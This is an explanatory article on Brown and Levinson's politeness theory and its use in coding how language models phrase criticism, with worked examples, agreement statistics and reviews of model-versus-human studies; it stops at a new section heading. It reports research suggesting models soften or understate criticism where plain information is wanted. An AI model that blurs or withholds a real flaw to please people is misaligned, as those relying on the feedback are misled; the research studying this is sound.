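# Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies and how language models phrase feedback and criticism

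## Face, criticism and Brown and Levinson's strategies

Politeness theory describes how people word things that their listeners may not want to hear. Its best-known version comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In *Universals in language usage* (1978), they compared polite speech in Tamil, in Tzeltal (a Mayan language of southern Mexico) and in the English of England and the United States, and found close parallels. *Politeness* (1987) reissued the essay as a book, with a new introduction on the research that the first edition had prompted. Researchers have since applied their categories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now write a good deal of feedback, such as comments on essays, reviews of papers and advice about drafts or plans.

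A town planner might argue in a short memo that a new bus lane has made a street safer, because accidents there fell by a fifth in the year after the lane opened. The planner did not look at any other street, and accidents fell by about as much across the whole town, so the conclusion does not follow from the figures. A colleague who notices this has five options, in Brown and Levinson's terms.

| Option | What the colleague writes back |
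|---|---|
| Bald on-record | "The figures don't support the conclusion. Accidents fell just as much on other streets." |
| Positive politeness | "Great question to pick, and the chart is really clear. Let's get the conclusion to match: accidents fell on the other streets too." |
| Negative politeness | "I may be missing something, but could the fall have another cause? It might be worth checking a few other streets, if you have time." |
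| Off-record | "Wasn't it a quiet year on the roads generally?" |
| Not speaking | "Thanks for this. I've fixed two typos." |

The colleague has the same judgement in mind each time, but the replies convey different amounts of it. The colleague states the flaw in the bald and positively polite replies, raises it as a possibility in the negatively polite one, and leaves the planner to work it out from the off-record one. The planner could not learn of it from the reply that contains only thanks and typos. Brown and Levinson wanted to explain why a sensible speaker would ever choose to convey less.

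### Face and what threatens it

Brown and Levinson's explanation starts from face, in the sense of "losing face". They took the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose 1955 essay "On Face-Work", published in *Psychiatry*, was reprinted in his collection *Interaction Ritual* (1967). Goffman defined face there as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by the way he conducts himself in an encounter. The claim stands only if other people cooperate, and Goffman described face as "only on loan" from society. For example, a planner who circulates a memo on road safety claims to be able to read accident figures, and anyone who points out the memo's missing comparison weakens that claim.

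People ordinarily protect one another's face as well as their own. In Goffman's account, this produces a working acceptance in which people let one another's claims stand, with a fair amount of lip service. He regarded keeping face as a condition of most encounters and seldom as their purpose. He compared studying it to studying traffic rules, which teaches us how people move but not where they are going. He also distinguished insults from what he called incidental offences, which a person may well foresee but commits anyway, "although not out of spite". Honest criticism fits that description. Goffman wrote mainly about people in the same room, but he thought most of his account also applied to written contact, in a weaker form.

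Brown and Levinson treated face as a public self-image made up of two wants, which competent adults have and know one another to have. Positive face is the wish to be approved of and to have one's wants and work valued. In the book's wording, a person wants his wants to "be desirable to at least some others". Negative face is the wish to act without interference from other people. "Negative" refers to the absence of interference, as in "negative liberty", and doesn't mean bad. Brown and Levinson also assumed that speakers are rational, in that they have aims and choose wording that serves those aims.

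Brown and Levinson call an utterance a face-threatening act if by its nature it goes against one of these wants, however kindly the speaker means it. Criticism, disagreement and complaint mainly threaten positive face, because they show the hearer that somebody does not value what he has done. Orders, requests, suggestions and advice threaten negative face, because they press the hearer to do something. Feedback on a piece of work usually contains both kinds of threat. "The conclusion doesn't follow" is a judgement on the planner's competence, and "check some other streets" presses the planner to do more work.

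The suggestion threatens the planner's freedom even though the planner can ignore it, because it creates a choice that the planner did not have to make before. Teaching notes from PolyU, a university in Hong Kong, explain that refusing something a person has specifically asked for is harder than leaving undone something nobody mentioned. Refusals threaten face as well. Goffman observed that social relationships consist partly of voluntary help, so turning down a request is "potentially destructive of the asker's face".

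A human critic has something to lose too, so softening a criticism can protect the person making it as much as the person receiving it. If accidents turn out to have held steady in the rest of the town, the colleague who wrote the bald reply looks careless, while the one who wrote "I may be missing something" has already acknowledged that they could be wrong.

### The five options and what each one costs

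*Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a University of Southampton teaching text, reproduces Brown and Levinson's options as a tree. The colleague first decides whether to raise the flaw at all. If they raise it, they can do so on record, which makes their intention plain, or off record, so that nobody can hold them to a single meaning. On record, they can state the criticism baldly or add redress, which is wording that shows they intend no loss of face. Redress is either positive or negative, matching the two kinds of face.

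Bald on-record criticism is the hardest to misunderstand. It also earns the speaker credit for honesty and avoids any appearance of manipulation, since the wording isn't softened, but it may strike the reader as tactless. If the colleague replies to the whole team, everyone sees the correction, which puts more pressure on the planner to fix the memo but also increases the embarrassment.

Positive politeness keeps the criticism on record and surrounds it with approval, interest or common ground. Brown and Levinson reason that criticism stings much less when it comes with an assertion of friendship, because the threat is then limited to one piece of work and leaves the general regard intact. The "let's" in the example also softens the criticism, by making the flaw a joint problem. This strategy presumes a closeness that the reader may not feel. A more practical risk in feedback is that a reader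 hoping for praise may not read past the praise.

In negative politeness, the speaker is restrained, using hedges, questions, apologies and impersonal wording. This shows the planner respect and leaves room to decline. But a hedge can express either tact or uncertainty. A colleague who asks "Could the fall have another cause?" might be certain and tactful, or might not know. In a 2015 study of this ambiguity, the psychologists Miroslav Sirota and Marie Juanchich asked people to tell a friend about a 50% chance of bad news: that the friend's new car would break down, or that the friend's shares would lose value. People who meant to be tactful or cautious conveyed a lower probability than people who meant to inform, so a friend who took them literally would have underestimated the risk.

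An off-record criticism is a hint that the speaker could deny having made. Goffman had already described this "language of hint", in which the sender does not act as though he had officially delivered a message, and the recipient is free to act as though none had arrived. The speaker gets credit for tact and avoids responsibility for the damaging interpretation, while the planner gets the chance to notice the problem and announce it as his own discovery. Steven Pinker, in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* (2007), was wary of stopping at the common-sense view that people hint to save face, and brought in game theory. A veiled bribe, for instance, can work because a corrupt official will understand it while an honest one cannot prove it. A critic's hint works similarly, since a receptive planner will understand it while one who would take offence has nothing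 definite to object to. But a planner may also miss the hint, agree that it was a quiet year, and send the memo to the council.

Finally, the colleague can leave the criticism out. This avoids all offence but fails to communicate the problem. A doctor who never brings up a patient's weight is doing this. The speaker withholds only the face-threatening act, so even a long, friendly and helpful reply can omit the one thing that mattered. Goffman wrote that, through careful ambiguity, other people's face can be preserved "even if their welfare is not".

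Brown and Levinson rank the options in this order, from the bald statement up to silence, and expect speakers to move up the list as the threat to face grows. They give two reasons why even a careful speaker shouldn't always stay near the top. Doing so gives up the benefits of the blunter options, especially clarity. A great deal of redress also leads readers to infer that the threat must be serious. For example, three sentences of apology before a remark about a typo will make the planner wonder what is wrong with the memo.

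Brown and Levinson's ranking of politeness strategies fits requests better than criticism. They rank negative politeness as safer than positive politeness, partly because it addresses the want that a request infringes, the want to be left alone, while positive politeness may address any of the hearer's wants. Criticism instead infringes the want for approval, which praise addresses directly. The ranking, which critics of the theory have also disputed on other grounds, therefore gives no strong reason to think that a hedged criticism is gentler than one accompanied by praise.

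### Sub-strategies that matter for criticism

Brown and Levinson divide positive politeness into 15 sub-strategies, negative politeness into 10 and off-record speech into another 15. Many concern requests, greetings or small talk, and only some appear regularly in comments on someone's work.

The first positive politeness strategy is to notice something about the hearer that the hearer would want noticed, as in "you've clearly gone through every police report for that street". The second is to exaggerate approval, as in "an absolutely brilliant chart". The two look alike, but the remark about the police reports is specific, and the planner could check it. "Absolutely brilliant" overstates what the colleague thinks, so a planner who believes it has a false idea of the chart.

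Speakers can avoid disagreement in several ways. One is token agreement, as in "Yes, accidents did fall, but they fell everywhere." Another is the white lie, as when a colleague finds the memo unconvincing but calls it convincing. Brown and Levinson's scheme counts this as positive politeness and does not distinguish it from sincere praise, because it classifies wording by the want it serves, regardless of whether the wording is true.

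Hedging and questioning form a single sub-strategy of negative politeness. "Perhaps", "might" and "somewhat" weaken a claim or suggestion, and a question leaves the decision to the hearer. Impersonalising leaves people out of the sentence. For example, "it isn't clear that the conclusion follows" mentions neither the colleague who finds it unclear nor the planner who wrote it. Related devices express the fault as a noun phrase ("the lack of a comparison") or a general rule ("before-and-after figures need a comparison street"). All of these leave the criticism on record, so the planner can still tell what is wrong.

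Hedges are hard to count by strategy because they appear twice in Brown and Levinson's scheme. Brown and Levinson list hedged opinions under positive politeness, as a way of avoiding open disagreement, and list hedges again under negative politeness, as a way of not presuming or pressing. "It's sort of convincing" is an example of the first, and "you might perhaps add another street" is an example of the second. Classifying a hedge requires considering which of the hearer's wants the speaker is attending to, since the same word can belong to either category.

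Paul Grice's account of conversation explains how off-record criticism works. Speakers normally try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and when a speaker obviously doesn't, listeners look for a reason and infer an unstated meaning. Each off-record sub-strategy exploits one of these expectations. A hint such as "accidents fell across the whole town last year" seems irrelevant until the planner connects it with the memo. Understatement gives less information than the speaker has. A critic who writes "the evidence isn't overwhelming" about worthless evidence relies on the reader to infer that it is much worse than the words suggest. A vague comment such as "some parts could be stronger" leaves open which parts are weak and how weak they are.

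Whether an indirect criticism stays off record depends on the reader. Brown and Levinson note that understatement, irony and rhetorical questions are often on record in practice, because the context allows only one sensible interpretation. An experienced referee knows that "not entirely convincing" means unconvincing, but a first-year student may take it to mean nearly convincing.

People also mix the strategies. A single sentence can open with praise, hedge the criticism and end in a hint, so a researcher who codes a full review has to label it piece by piece. Jurgita Sribaitė found all four ways of delivering a face-threatening act in Lithuanian art reviews from the early and mid-1970s, even though the reviewers held the advantage over the artists and could presumably have been as blunt as they liked.

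### Weightiness

How far up the list a speaker goes depends, for Brown and Levinson, on how serious the threat is. They call this its weightiness and compute it as a sum:

$$W = D + P + R$$

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, which is the same in both directions. *P* is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, so it changes when the two swap roles. *R* is the rank of the imposition in their culture. For a suggestion, *R* depends on the time, effort or goods the hearer would have to give. For a criticism, it depends on the gap between how the hearer would like to appear and how the criticism makes them appear, so the same remark about statistics has a higher *R* for a statistician than for a poet.

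Brown and Levinson gave no units for distance, power or rank, but an invented scale from 1 (least) to 5 (most) can show how their sum behaves. Suppose two planners of the same grade have shared an office for years, and one has to tell the other about a mislabelled axis. Distance is 1, the hearer's power over the speaker is perhaps 2, and the rank of the criticism is 1. The total is 4, close to the minimum of 3, so we would expect the speaker to say something like "your y-axis is wrong".

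Suppose an analyst three weeks into the job has to tell the head of department, whom she has met twice, that the main conclusion of his report is mistaken. Distance is 4, power is 5 and rank is 5, for a total of 14 out of 15. Brown and Levinson would expect her to hint at the mistake or say nothing. If the head of department finds the same mistake in the analyst's report, distance and rank stay the same but power drops to 1. The total is now 10, so he can be much plainer than she could.

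The formula can give very different criticisms the same score. One office-mate telling the other that her main conclusion is wrong scores 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. A planner pointing out a trivial slip to a complete stranger of the same grade scores 5 + 2 + 1, which is also 8. The formula therefore predicts that the two speakers will take about equal care, although one is rejecting a month's work and the other is correcting a date. Brown and Levinson thought that simple addition worked surprisingly well, but they allowed that the true rule might be more complicated. They also set no thresholds, so the formula can rank situations but can't determine the total at which a speaker should switch from a hedge to a hint.

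Speakers can also try to change distance, power and rank through how they speak. Someone who is blunt with a new acquaintance may be claiming a friendship that does not exist yet, and suddenly turning formal with an old friend may be an insult.

### When to expect bluntness

Brown and Levinson describe several conditions in which bald criticism is the normal choice. One is urgency, as in "Watch out!" Another is talk centred on a task, where both people care more about the job than about the wording, as in "Pass me the hammer." A proofreader's "delete comma" and a programmer's note that line 40 divides by zero also fit here. Speakers are also blunt when the remark plainly serves the hearer's interests. The book's examples include "Your headlights are on" and a speaker who tells someone that his wig is askew and offers to fix it. Both remarks point out a mistake, but the threat to face is small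 compared with the favour. Lastly, people speak baldly when they have little reason to care about the hearer's face, because they hold the power or do not mind giving offence.

Feedback that somebody has asked for meets at least two of these conditions, because it concerns a task and the writer stands to gain from it. One would therefore expect a lot of blunt wording in reviews and comments on drafts. But work can be close to a person's self-image, which raises *R*, and most criticism of a draft isn't urgent, so the critic has time to find kinder wording.

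People do not always speak directly, even in urgent situations. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu gave airline captains and first officers a scenario in which the aircraft had to change course to avoid a thunderstorm, and asked each group how they would raise it with the other. The captains overwhelmingly gave commands, while the first officers hinted.

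## Sorting the sentences of a model's review into the categories

Suppose the planner with the bus-lane memo asks a chatbot instead of a colleague for comments. The memo has other faults besides the missing comparison. The fall in accidents of a fifth is a drop from ten to eight, which could easily be chance. The planner also gives the wrong opening date for the lane, forecasts next year's accidents in one vague sentence, and asks the council for three more lanes without saying what they would cost. The review below is a constructed example with the mixture of praise, hedging and plain correction that chatbots often produce. The table lists its ten clauses in order.

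| | Clause | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The opening is strong," | Positive politeness | Praises the work just before a criticism |
| 2 | "but the evidence is thin." | Bald on-record | Gives a verdict with no softening in the clause |
| 3 | "The conclusion might not hold," | Negative politeness, provisionally | "Might" weakens the verdict, but could also express doubt |
| 4 | "because accidents may have fallen on other streets too." | No strategy | The model has no figures for other streets, so "may" is simply accurate |
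| 5 | "Could you add a few streets without a bus lane?" | Negative politeness | The question leaves the decision to the planner |
| 6 | "I found the paragraph on traffic counts hard to follow," | Negative politeness | Limits the complaint to one reader |
| 7 | "and the forecast isn't the most detailed." | Off-record | Understates: the forecast is one vague sentence |
| 8 | "The date in paragraph two is wrong." | Bald on-record | Corrects an error plainly |
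| 9 | "Let's tighten the summary as well." | Positive politeness | Makes the editing a joint job |
| 10 | "Councillors usually ask what a new lane costs." | Off-record | Hints that the memo gives no cost |

To label a clause, a coder first decides whether it contains a face-threatening act or softens one nearby. If the writer could plausibly deny having criticised anything, the clause is off-record. Otherwise the coder looks for redress and decides which kind of face it serves. A criticism without redress is bald. Clause 8 is easy to label this way, but two careful coders could disagree about clauses 3 and 7.

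### Tactful and uncertain hedges

"The conclusion might not hold" counts as negative politeness only if the reviewer hedges to be tactful. If the reviewer is unsure, "might" is accurate, and removing it would overstate the reviewer's confidence.

*You might think about slightly revising the title* (Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell, 2023) studies hedges in conversations between teenagers tutoring each other in algebra. It distinguishes propositional hedges, which blur the content of a claim ("You are kind of wrong"), from relational hedges, which present the claim as somebody's opinion ("I think that you are wrong"). Either type can express tact or doubt, so the form of a hedge isn't enough to categorize the sentence.

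Readers also have trouble telling the difference. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Treglia (2008) asked a student, Juan, whether his teacher's hedged comment meant she was unsure or trying to be kind. He answered "Probably" and added that it made no difference to him, because she hadn't said his work was right.

A researcher can test a model's hedge by asking the model a follow-up question. The simplest is a request for a plain verdict: "Do the memo's figures support its conclusion? Answer yes, no or can't tell." If the model answers "no", the original hedge was probably tactful. If it answers "can't tell" and explains what information is missing, the hedge probably expressed some real doubt.

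The question has to be precise because clause 3 combines two claims. The first is that the bus lane made the street safer, which may well be true, but nobody can tell from the memo. The second is that the memo's figures show this, and they certainly don't. "Might not hold" is therefore an honest hedge when applied to the first claim, but it softens a definite criticism of the second.

A plain-verdict test can also mislead. A model may give a firm answer only because the question required one, and offering "can't tell" as an answer helps with this. It may also back down because the question sounded like a challenge, in which case it helps to repeat the question in fresh conversations.

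Researchers can also change the situation and see whether the hedge goes away. If they supply figures showing that accidents fell by a fifth across the whole town, any real doubt should disappear, so a "might" that remains looks like tact. Or they can present the memo as the work of a stranger who will never read the review. Doubt about the evidence shouldn't depend on who reads the review, so a hedge that disappears in this version was probably there for the planner's sake.

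Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty with hedging in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*. They reworded the remarks of language models playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, to see whether politeness affected how the other players treated the speaker. They left negative politeness out of that experiment because a hedge changes how strongly a speaker commits to a claim as well as how polite the claim is. If a study counts every hedge as negative politeness, its figure is best read as an upper limit on tactful hedging.

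### Understatement and silence

An understatement counts as off-record only if the speaker could still deny the criticism. If someone asks how her talk went and a colleague says "It wasn't terrible", the remark is off-record because he can insist he meant it was fine. If he says "It wasn't terrible, but you should rewrite it before Friday", he can't deny the criticism, so the first half is a hedge on an open criticism.

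Coders sometimes need information from outside the text to categorize a sentence. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) collected feedback from people and models on imaginary performances, and specified the speaker's true opinion of each on a scale from zero to three hearts. They labelled "It was not good" as understatement at zero hearts. They labelled "It was interesting" as off-record vagueness at zero hearts, although the same words about a three-heart performance could be a sincere compliment. The lists they used had no category for negation, so they coded it by context, either as understatement or as avoiding disagreement, which is a form of positive politeness.

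Li and colleagues later tested a model annotator on 135 of these labelled items. It recognised all 31 bald items but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones. They attributed the difference to the hearts, which the original labellers had known about. The label on clause 7 also depends on outside knowledge, because "isn't the most detailed" would be a quibble if the forecast had run to two thorough pages.

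Researchers also distinguish hedging from hinting in different ways. Raphalen and colleagues count "kind of" as a hedge. Zhao and Hawkins's instructions for their model annotators list "I kind of disagree" as an example of off-record vagueness and "somewhat unclear" as an example of understatement, but put "maybe" and "perhaps" under negative politeness. Two teams could therefore report quite different amounts of off-record criticism in the same reviews.

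If a review doesn't mention a fault, there is no sentence to code. The constructed review doesn't mention the tiny number of accidents, and its labels would be the same if the planner had counted thousands. To detect the omission, a researcher needs a separate list of the memo's faults, either by asking an expert or by planting the faults in advance. This memo has five: the missing comparison, the small numbers, the wrong date, the vague forecast and the missing cost. The model raised four of them, though it only hinted at one.

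Leaving out a point can make a review look blunter. Two of the ten clauses are bald, or 20%. If the model had also left out its hint about cost, two of nine would be bald, or 22%, although the planner would have learned less.

### Four ways teachers soften comments

Much of the research on written feedback uses different labels from Brown and Levinson's. In *Sugaring the pill*, Hyland and Hyland (2001) analysed two teachers' written comments to students of English as a second language over a whole course. Praise was the most common function, but the teachers often used it to soften a criticism or suggestion. They also softened comments with hedges, questions and personal attribution, in which the teacher responds as an ordinary reader instead of an expert. In *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue*, Hyland (2025) gives examples of each form, and most fit Brown and Levinson's categories.

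| Form | A teacher's comment | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comment | "Vocabulary is good but grammar is not accurate" | Positive politeness, then a bald criticism |
| Hedge | "There is possibly too much information here." | Negative politeness |
| Question | "The first two paragraphs – do they need joining?" | Negative politeness |
| Personal attribution | "I find it hard to know what the main point of each paragraph is." | Usually negative politeness |

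Paired comments fit least well, because the term also covers a criticism followed by a suggestion. In one of Treglia's examples, a teacher calls the start of an essay "very sudden" and then says it needs a more general statement. The suggestion is useful, but it is also a second demand on the student, and neither half contains redress. Both halves would be bald under Brown and Levinson's categories, but the whole comment would count as softened under the teachers' categories.

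Personal attribution is close to a hedge such as "I think", since it presents a verdict as one person's reaction. Impersonal wording also counts as negative politeness, even though it does the opposite. When a chatbot writes "I found this hard to follow", the phrase softens the criticism as it would if a teacher wrote it, but it's less clear what experience it describes.

Questions also need careful sorting. Hyland includes "Did you check your spelling carefully?" among the softened forms, but a student could easily take it as a reproach.

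Teachers vary a great deal in how often they use these forms. Treglia applied adapted versions of the definitions to 385 comments by two teachers at an American community college. The teachers softened 15% of the comments and gave plain directives in 53%. Of the 58 softened comments, 21 used hedging words, 17 were questions, 12 were paired comments and 8 were personal attributions. She reports that the two teachers in Hyland and Hyland's study softened 68%. A model that softened 40% of its comments would soften more than Treglia's teachers but less than Hyland and Hyland's, so a human baseline has to come from people doing the same task as the model.

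### Clause, sentence or whole response

Percentages also depend on what a coder counts. The ten clauses of the constructed review make up seven sentences. Bald criticism appears in 20% of the clauses, 29% of the sentences (two of seven) and, if the unit is the whole response, 100% of responses. If each sentence can have only one label and the coder labels the first sentence as praise, the sentence figure drops to 14%. If the whole review gets a single label, it would probably be negative politeness, and the figure for bald criticism would be zero.

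The same effect appears in real data. In the tutoring conversations that Raphalen and colleagues studied, 1,964 of 23,156 clauses, or about 8%, contained a hedge. The conversations came from 12 pairs of teenagers who met five times each, so there were an average of about 33 hedged clauses per session. The share of sessions containing a hedge would therefore presumably be close to 100%.

Larger units also cause coders to miss things. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label whole sentences from TED talks by the kind of evaluation they expressed, such as an emotion or a moral judgement. One speaker said that biologists get furious with him because there is absolutely no evidence yet for life beyond Earth. One student labelled only the fury and another only the remark about evidence, so they disagreed because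 they had judged different parts of the sentence. The researchers suggest splitting such sentences into clauses.

Splitting, however, separates redress from the criticism it was meant to soften. "But the evidence is thin" is bald on its own, but the planner reads it straight after a compliment. Clause-by-clause coding therefore makes paired comments look harsher than they are. A sensible compromise is to label each clause and also record whether a neighbouring clause softens it. Zhao and Hawkins instead labelled individual words and phrases, with up to three strategies for each. Their examples of off-record contradiction include "It was great, however, it needs improvement", although the second half states the criticism openly.

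Close coding is also slow. In *A Systemic Functional Linguistics Discourse Analysis of Learner-Centered, Generative AI Feedback*, Zapata, Tzirides and colleagues analyzed only 12 of 141 model-written reviews of graduate students' work in detail, because examining every clause of the full set was impractical.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Because many labels are open to argument, researchers usually have two people code the same text independently and then measure how well they agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because two coders who labelled 40 clauses at random as softened or not would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

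| | B: softened | B: not softened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: softened | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| A: not softened | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

They agree on 16 + 18 = 34 clauses, so observed agreement is 34/40, or 0.85. To find the agreement expected by chance, keep each coder's totals and suppose that they scattered their marks at random. A marks half of the clauses and B marks 45%, so both would mark the same clause 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the time. Both would leave it unmarked 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually filled:

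$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch's widely used 1977 scale, 0.70 counts as "substantial" agreement.

Disagreements lower kappa much more when a category is rare. Suppose the same coders look for off-record criticism and each mark 4 of the 40 clauses, but only 1 clause is marked by both. They still agree on 34 clauses, or 85%, because they both marked 1 and both left 33 unmarked. But chance agreement is now 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.17. A study may therefore report 85% agreement on off-record criticism even though its coders can hardly recognise it.

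For the same raw agreement, kappa is higher when there are several equally common categories, because chance agreement is lower. Two of the researchers in Li and colleagues' study sorted 52 remarks into Brown and Levinson's four spoken strategies. A similar number of remarks had been written in each strategy. The two agreed on 43 remarks, or 83%, which gives a kappa of 0.77. When they judged whether the rewording had preserved each remark's meaning, kappa was only 0.14, because one of them found far more losses of meaning than the other.

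High agreement only shows that coders are consistent. If both coders label every "might" as tact, they will agree on all of them and still mislabel the ones that express real doubt.

### Model annotators and word lists

Researchers with thousands of reviews often use a language model to label them. In a related field, *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used models to label persuasion strategies in conversations about charitable donations. Raw agreement between models was 84–88%, with kappas of 0.66–0.75, much like the figures for the two coders above. An expert who reviewed 100 of the labels accepted 84. In most of the others, a model had confused similar strategies, such as an appeal to emotion and an appeal to empathy.

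An error rate of that size can hide the effect researchers are looking for. Zhao and Hawkins had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet label politeness strategies, and checked every label by hand. The models sometimes gave the same words different labels in different responses, and sometimes invented strategies that weren't on the list. On a measure where 0 means two sets of labels have identical proportions, GPT-4.1's labels differed from the corrected ones by 0.073 and Claude's by 0.026. The difference between human and model feedback, which the study was meant to measure, was smaller than either, at 0.023.

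Success on one kind of text also doesn't guarantee success on another. The model annotator that Li and colleagues used matched 91% of the agreed human labels on remarks from the Werewolf game, but only 70% on feedback about performances. A check therefore needs to use the kind of text under study. It also needs to report each category separately, because a good score on bald criticism may hide a failure on hints.

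Human labels aren't automatically better than a model's. Imamovic and colleagues found that models agreed with an experienced linguist more closely than the trained students did on all three types of evaluation, though agreement was modest for both. They recommend checking model labels for each new task. For politeness, the people checking also need written rules for cases like clause 7, or they will replace the model's inconsistencies with their own.

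Word-list tools are fully consistent, since the same words always produce the same count. The best known comes from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. They listed 20 markers, including thanks, apologies, "please", "could you", hedging verbs and words with positive or negative associations, and wrote rules to find them in a sentence. They also had people rate the politeness of over 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia requests could tell the politest quarter from the rudest with 84% accuracy on Wikipedia but only 68% on Stack Exchange, where human raters reached 81%.

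Feedback differs even more from the requests they studied. Requests that began with "you", such as "You've reverted yourself", tended to seem rude, but a comment on a draft may well begin "You've explained this clearly." Their list counts "Nice work so far" as deference, but in a review it is ordinary praise. All five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 62% of the rudest quarter of the Wikipedia requests, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. A good deal of feedback is probably about as polite as the requests in those middle quarters.

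Word lists work best for hedges, which depend heavily on particular words. Even for hedges, Raphalen and colleagues found that "just" and "would" had misled the human coders who first labelled their data, and had to remove "I would kill you!" from the category. They also cite "I think that you are an idiot", where "I think" does not soften the insult. In the constructed review, a word list would match "could you" in clause 5 and probably "strong" and "wrong" in clauses 1 and 8. It would match nothing in "Councillors usually ask what a new lane costs."

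## Experiments that fix the quality of the work and compare people with models

Experimenters can separate tact from doubt by inventing a speaker, stating her opinion of the work and asking only how she would word it. Because her opinion is given, any softening in the wording is probably tact. People and language models can do the same task, which provides a human baseline.

### Eight ways to describe a poem

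Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, gave 202 people in the United States short stories about someone asking for feedback. In one, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how good it was. The story gives Ann's true opinion, as zero to three hearts, and her goal, which is to inform Bob accurately, to make him feel good, or both.

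Participants used two menus to choose what Ann would probably say. One offered "It was" and "It wasn't", and the other offered "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing", giving eight possible answers. Each participant saw every combination of the three goals and four ratings once.

Ann's two goals, to inform and to be kind, conflict only when the poem is bad. When she had both goals in those stories, participants tended to have her use negation, as in "It wasn't terrible," more than when she wanted only to inform and somewhat more than when she wanted only to be kind. The second difference is less certain because its 95% interval came close to zero.

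Another 51 people judged which ratings each phrase literally fits. "Not terrible" suited two or three hearts, and one heart to some extent, so a literal-minded Bob would guess about 1.5 hearts on average. Ann thinks the poem deserves no hearts, so her answer is an understatement in Brown and Levinson's sense, and it misleads Bob unless he realises she is being nice. Yoon and colleagues explained the pattern with a mathematical model in which speakers also want to come across as kind and honest.

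### The same menu for language models

Zhao and Hawkins gave this task to 11 language models, nearly all released in 2024. They used 13 settings, including a concert and a presentation, and added a version of each story with no stated goal, for 208 stories in all. Each model responded to each story 30 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.

They then compared how often models and people chose each phrase. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the phrases, from most to least popular, while Pearson's also depends on how often each was chosen. In both, 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

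| Model | All goals, Spearman | To be kind, Spearman | To inform, Spearman | To be kind, Pearson | To inform, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
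| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.11 |

The small Llama models, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), gave responses that bore almost no relation to people's, and they often failed to do the task. Models with 70 billion or more parameters did much better, and Zhao and Hawkins conclude that tactful wording emerges mainly in larger models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, matched people no better than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that scored 0.43.

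The larger models reproduced the main human result. When the speaker had both goals and the performance earned zero hearts, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad", as people did. Its choices for good performances were also close to people's.

People's answers were spread over several phrases, though, while a model usually gave the same answer every time. If 60% of people had Ann say "It wasn't terrible" and 40% "It wasn't good", a model would typically choose "It wasn't terrible" in all 30 attempts. Zhao and Hawkins tried to add variety by describing the speaker in more detail, for example as an Asian man from Boston with 19 years' experience as a teacher, but this made hardly any difference. The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human answers came from 202 different people who each saw a given combination of goal and rating once. Asking one model 30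 times is more like asking one person 30 times, and that person might be just as consistent.

### Softening when the goal is to inform

When people's only goal was to inform someone about a poor performance, they often chose "It was bad." Zhao and Hawkins report that models sometimes used softer wording, and suggest that models overuse politeness where directness would be better. They base this partly on models matching people less well when the goal was to inform than when it was to be kind.

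Their figures give this mixed support. When the goal was to inform, the Pearson correlation was lower for eight of the 11 models, as claimed, but the Spearman correlation was higher for eight of the 11. The two measures can disagree because Pearson's depends heavily on the few phrases that most people choose, while Spearman's gives as much weight to the order of the unpopular ones. A model can therefore rank the phrases much as people do and still put nearly all its answers on people's second choice. A model could produce this pattern by choosing "It wasn't good" where most people choose "It was bad", but a correlation doesn't show whether the model's choice was softer or harsher. GPT-4o, the model closest to people overall, matched them slightly better on both measures when the goal was to inform.

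Zhao and Hawkins suggest that the softening may come from training models to be "helpful and harmless". If so, models with this training should match informative people less well than the same models without it. They tested both versions of two large models, and the trained versions matched people better, with Pearson correlations of 0.46 against 0.36 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.65 against 0.47 for Qwen2.5-72B. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, because the same training also makes models better at following instructions in general.

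The stories with no stated goal are closest to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot for feedback rarely tell it how kind to be. On these stories, GPT-4o's answers had almost the same rank order as when it was told to inform (rank correlation 0.99). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's rank order was closer to that of its answers when told to pursue both goals (0.80, against 0.64 for informing). By Pearson's correlation, however, Llama's answers were closer to those it gave when told to inform (0.92, against 0.83 for both goals), so its default goal is unclear.

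The set-up can also affect the results. *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, a shorter conference paper by Zhao and Hawkins on the same experiments, reports that replacing a five-point rating scale with the four-point one lowered Llama-3.1-70B's correlation with people from 0.69 to 0.59. People answered much the same way on either scale.

### Letting people and models write their own feedback

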